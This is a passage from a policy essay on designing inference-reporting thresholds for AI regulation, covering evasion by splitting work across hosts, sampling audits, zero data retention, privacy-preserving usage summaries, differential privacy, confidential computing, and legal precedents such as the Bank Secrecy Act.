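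Legislators could address deliberate splitting or relabeling by borrowing from the law on cash deposits and prohibiting any arrangement whose purpose is to avoid the trigger. A fine would be more proportionate than prison for a missed report. Purpose would be difficult to prove, because a company can say that it hired a second host for reliability or switched to a smaller model to save money, and it may be telling the truth. The rule would work best against arrangements that make no commercial sense, or where the company's own messages show that it meant to avoid the trigger.

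Dean and Larsen want companies to state explicitly that they haven't mislabeled work or used computing outside the audited system. The statement would appear somewhere false reporting carries penalties, such as a company's financial disclosures, which they expect would make executives check the figures themselves. Companies would also describe perhaps 30 projects they had labeled as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute each used. If 10% of that compute were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If 2% were mislabeled, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognize from the description that the project was mislabeled.

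A regulator can also cover cases that the general rule misses if the law lets it name particular companies or lower the threshold for some of them. The US Treasury's financial crime unit now requires certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026). Meanwhile, the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds for banks, according to *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026). An AI regulator could likewise keep a high general threshold but set a lower one for every host of one widely used model.

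This power gives companies less reason to plan around a fixed number, but it leaves them unsure whether the law covers them, and they may challenge a designation in court. Designation can also be slow, as it was for ChatGPT, and California's law doesn't allow it. A regulator can designate a company only if it has some sign of what the company is doing, which is hardest to get when the agents work entirely inside the company.

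## What reporting would reveal about users and companies

Several measures against avoidance would give the regulator more detailed data. To add up a model's use across hosts, the regulator would need a report from every host, and to check whether a company has mislabeled its agents' work, it would have to look at individual jobs. The most detailed records could include a patient's questions about an illness or a bank's source code. Caputo credits rules based on training with putting the burden on large companies rather than users. An activity trigger could keep much of that advantage, depending on what it measures.

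### Five levels of detail

The table ranks possible reports from least to most intrusive.

| Report | Example | What a reader could learn | What needs this much detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company total | 30 trillion tokens in a month | The size of the business | A threshold for a company's total inference, GPU-hours or users |
| Totals by model, country or purpose | Tokens for each model; users in France; internal use | Which products are popular and where the company is putting its effort | A model's reach; national user thresholds; internal use |
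| Totals by customer | 2 billion tokens for one hospital | Who relies on which model, and how heavily | Finding a heavy user that spreads its work over several hosts |
| Records of single requests, without the text | Time, account, tokens and tools called | Working hours and habits | Checking how a company counted certain agent actions |
| Content | Prompts, answers and files | Almost anything a person might tell a model | Telling harmful agents from harmless ones |

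A company can report its total inference volume without sharing user data, because staff can add up the billing records and send the regulator one number. A trigger based on per-task inference could work the same way, since the company could find its longest runs in its own logs and report only their length.

Linking activity across hosts is harder. Suppose the start-up with 20,000 agents divided its 20 billion tokens a day equally among five hosts. Each host would see 4 billion, below the cutoff of 4.6 billion suggested earlier, and the full amount would show up only if the hosts reported customer totals under a shared identifier. Because the start-up knows its own total, a law could require heavy users to register themselves, as the SEC does with large traders, and avoid collecting every customer's total.

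People are harder to link across services than companies are. In the earlier example, two services both counted the same million people, and they would have to compare their user lists to remove the duplicates. They could scramble the email addresses first, but anyone with a list of addresses could scramble it the same way and look for matches. Some double counting seems acceptable to avoid tracking people between services.

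Even request records can't show whether an agent is harmful. An agent testing a bank's defenses for the bank and one looking for a way to rob it might call the same tools and use the same number of tokens. To tell them apart, a person or program has to read their instructions.

### Traffic that providers don't keep

Some of that text is deleted before anyone might ask for it. OpenAI normally keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Approved customers can instead have zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request.

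AI companies can still measure inference volume under zero-retention policies. In its documentation, OpenAI classifies usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customers' content. Dean and Larsen's proposed log would still cover zero-retention traffic, omitting only the transcript.

Providers can also use automated systems to classify each request in this traffic as it passes through. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero-retention agreements. A provider could therefore report how many requests its classifiers flagged for possible hacking. But some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

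For this reason, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models since June 9, 2026, including for most customers who previously had zero retention. Its staff can't read the conversations by default, and the system records each time one of the few approved reviewers accesses them. Many companies in regulated industries still found the requirement hard to accept.

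Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that look for patterns without showing their own staff the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storing the records in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer also controls the stored content or the keys to it, but OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert.

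A regulator could ask for the number of serious alerts of each kind without learning what anyone wrote. Investigating the alerts would be harder, because under Anthropic's design, if the customer itself were misusing the model, its own staff would be reviewing the evidence. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate severe risks. It also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report such material. Zero-retention contracts therefore already allow for a narrow legal duty to report content.

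Customers have largely had to trust providers to delete data as promised. Radar Digital's *OpenRouter removes ZDR badge from 125 endpoints after leaks* (2026) reports that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, removed the zero data retention (ZDR) badges after researchers using about 2 million prompts found that some went to third parties. Audits of these promises are starting. *Vercel adds audited ZDR label for AI model providers* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a scheme in which a security firm examines a provider's code and tests how it handles live traffic.

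Companies also face growing pressure to keep records. In a memo dated December 3, 2026, the US Justice Department asks prosecutors to consider whether a company can reliably reconstruct what its AI did from its records (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). The memo creates no new duty, and a company could keep such records itself even if its AI provider deleted them.

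### Summaries of what people do

A provider that keeps conversations can publish what they are about without publishing the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic uses for this, now called Anthropic Insights. A Claude model describes each conversation in a sample, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. Claude summarizes each remaining group, and a final check removes any summary that contains private information. Analysts see the summaries and the size of each group.

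Clio put 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford a monthly report. That accuracy is good enough to show that many people use a model for programming, but not to find rare dangers. If 1,000 of a million agent sessions were attacks on a system, a classifier that was right 94% of the time would flag 940 of the attacks along with about 60,000 harmless sessions.

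The published analysis also left out business customers, API traffic and zero-retention customers, which probably account for many of the agents a regulator would want to know about.

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system to ask their own questions, each about roughly 250,000 conversations. Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. A regulator that asked what risk each agent posed, without allowing the answer "none", would get an alarming but useless report that listed a risk for every agent.

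Experts disagree about how well the summaries protect people. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they couldn't. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of the system by adding their own chats, and recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted. The share fell when the system analyzed more chats at once. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical, partly because outsiders learn the sampling dates only after a study. A legal duty to report every month would remove that protection, since everyone would know the dates in advance.

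Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system whose published summaries satisfy

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the analysis, x and x′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible results. The smaller ε and δ are, the less any one conversation can affect what the company publishes. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding a conversation can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

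The method adds random noise, which barely affects the accuracy of a large count of people. With ε at 0.1, the noise would typically be about 10 people, which is negligible in a count of a million. Token counts need more noise because one customer can use so many tokens. If the calculation counted at most a billion tokens a day for each customer, the noise would be about 10 billion tokens, or 1% of the example chatbot's trillion.

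Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it gives much less protection to someone with thousands of conversations. It also covers only the published summaries, and Google's software still has to read the text. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes Google's later use of the method on requests to make and edit images.

### Confidential computing

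Special hardware can reduce the trust people must place in the company doing the analysis. In confidential computing, a chip keeps data in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't inspect, and produces a signed statement of which program is running there. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system, already in production at Google, in which users' devices encrypt their data and attach a list of the processing steps they allow. Outsiders can verify that the servers process the data only in protected hardware and apply differential privacy to every result.

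A regulator could publish a counting program and have providers run it on such hardware. The regulator would receive the total and proof that the right program had produced it, without anyone having to read requests. But as with Anthropic's FlashProve, a provider could still leave some of its traffic out of the count.

Ansari found in May 2026 that none of his four providers offered this protection through their model APIs, although the hardware was ready. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. For example, a customer who disputes a warning may have to show someone the text that the system was meant to hide.

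### Data protection and bank records

European law already favors the least detailed report that serves the purpose. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies and public bodies to keep personal data "limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. Request records tied to someone's account are usually personal data, while a company's token total isn't, because nobody can trace it to a person. A reporting law could require companies to hand over those records, but it would have to be proportionate, which is hard to argue if a total would serve as well. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" and to protect the trade secrets they receive.

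The closest American precedent is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which, with its regulations, made banks keep copies of customers' checks and report large cash transactions. The Supreme Court upheld these rules by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The majority held that keeping the copies wasn't an illegal search, because the government still needed a subpoena or similar legal process to see them. It rejected the banks' challenge to the cash reports because the banks were parties to the transactions and had a weaker claim to privacy than a person would. The Court didn't decide whether those reports violated depositors' rights, because the depositors who sued hadn't shown that the rule affected them.

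Justice Douglas dissented, writing that "a person is defined by the checks he writes", since they show who his doctors and political allies are and what he reads. Justice Marshall, also dissenting, thought that forcing a bank to copy the checks was itself a seizure. Justice Powell voted with the majority but warned that a large extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

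Requiring a company to report its token total seems lawful under this ruling. Prompts are much closer to the records that worried Douglas, and they often reveal more than a check does. The Court has also become more protective of records that companies hold about people. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location history from the phone company.

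### Identifying cloud customers

Banks must also find out who their customers are, and Egan and Heim would extend this know-your-customer duty to cloud companies. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some of their large training runs. The case for such rules is that there are few large cloud companies and they already keep billing records. For an activity trigger, verified identities would also show when one start-up held five accounts at five hosts.

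The main privacy objection is that many innocent customers would have to identify themselves so that the government could find a few dangerous ones. A journalist or dissident might have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a store of passport scans would attract thieves. Ansari cites work by Bernabei and colleagues on the privacy problems of overseeing compute, and adds that these problems are worse for inference because monitoring individual queries affects users in a way that monitoring training runs doesn't. Some customers would also move to foreign hosts or run open models themselves.

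A high threshold would address much of this. At the speed and price assumed earlier, the example model's inference costs about 22 cents per million tokens, so 4.6 billion tokens a day cost about $1,000 in chip time alone. Few private individuals spend that much. A threshold a tenth as high would still exclude almost everyone who uses a chatbot at home, and would make it much harder for a large user to avoid reporting by splitting its work among several hosts.

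### Trade secrets

The reports that intrude least on users can still be sensitive for companies. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages providers from releasing usage data, because rivals could learn about their user bases. A rival that saw both the tokens and the GPU-hours for one model could work out the cost of 22 cents per million tokens, and so how far the company could cut its prices. If internal use rose from 10% to 40% of a laboratory's inference, rivals might guess that its agents had become much better at research. Anthropic had METR's evidence on that subject redacted for a similar reason.

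A trigger works even if only the regulator sees the figures. The SEC keeps large traders' forms confidential, and California exempts its summaries of internal-use risks from public-records requests. If the figures were public, though, researchers could compare them with outside estimates of a company's chips, and voters could see whether the regulator was acting on what it knew. Unlike an oversight trigger, Dean and Larsen's plan needs public figures, because rivals have to see that everyone is slowing down.

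The best compromise is probably to file detailed figures in confidence and publish the names of the companies covered, with rounded totals a year later. If a provider's volume grows 40% a quarter, a year-old total would be about 26% of the current one, so rivals would learn little from it about present demand. Confidential files can leak, and foreign spies would want a database of every leading laboratory's internal activity, so the regulator has reason to leave the most detailed logs with the companies and inspect samples there.
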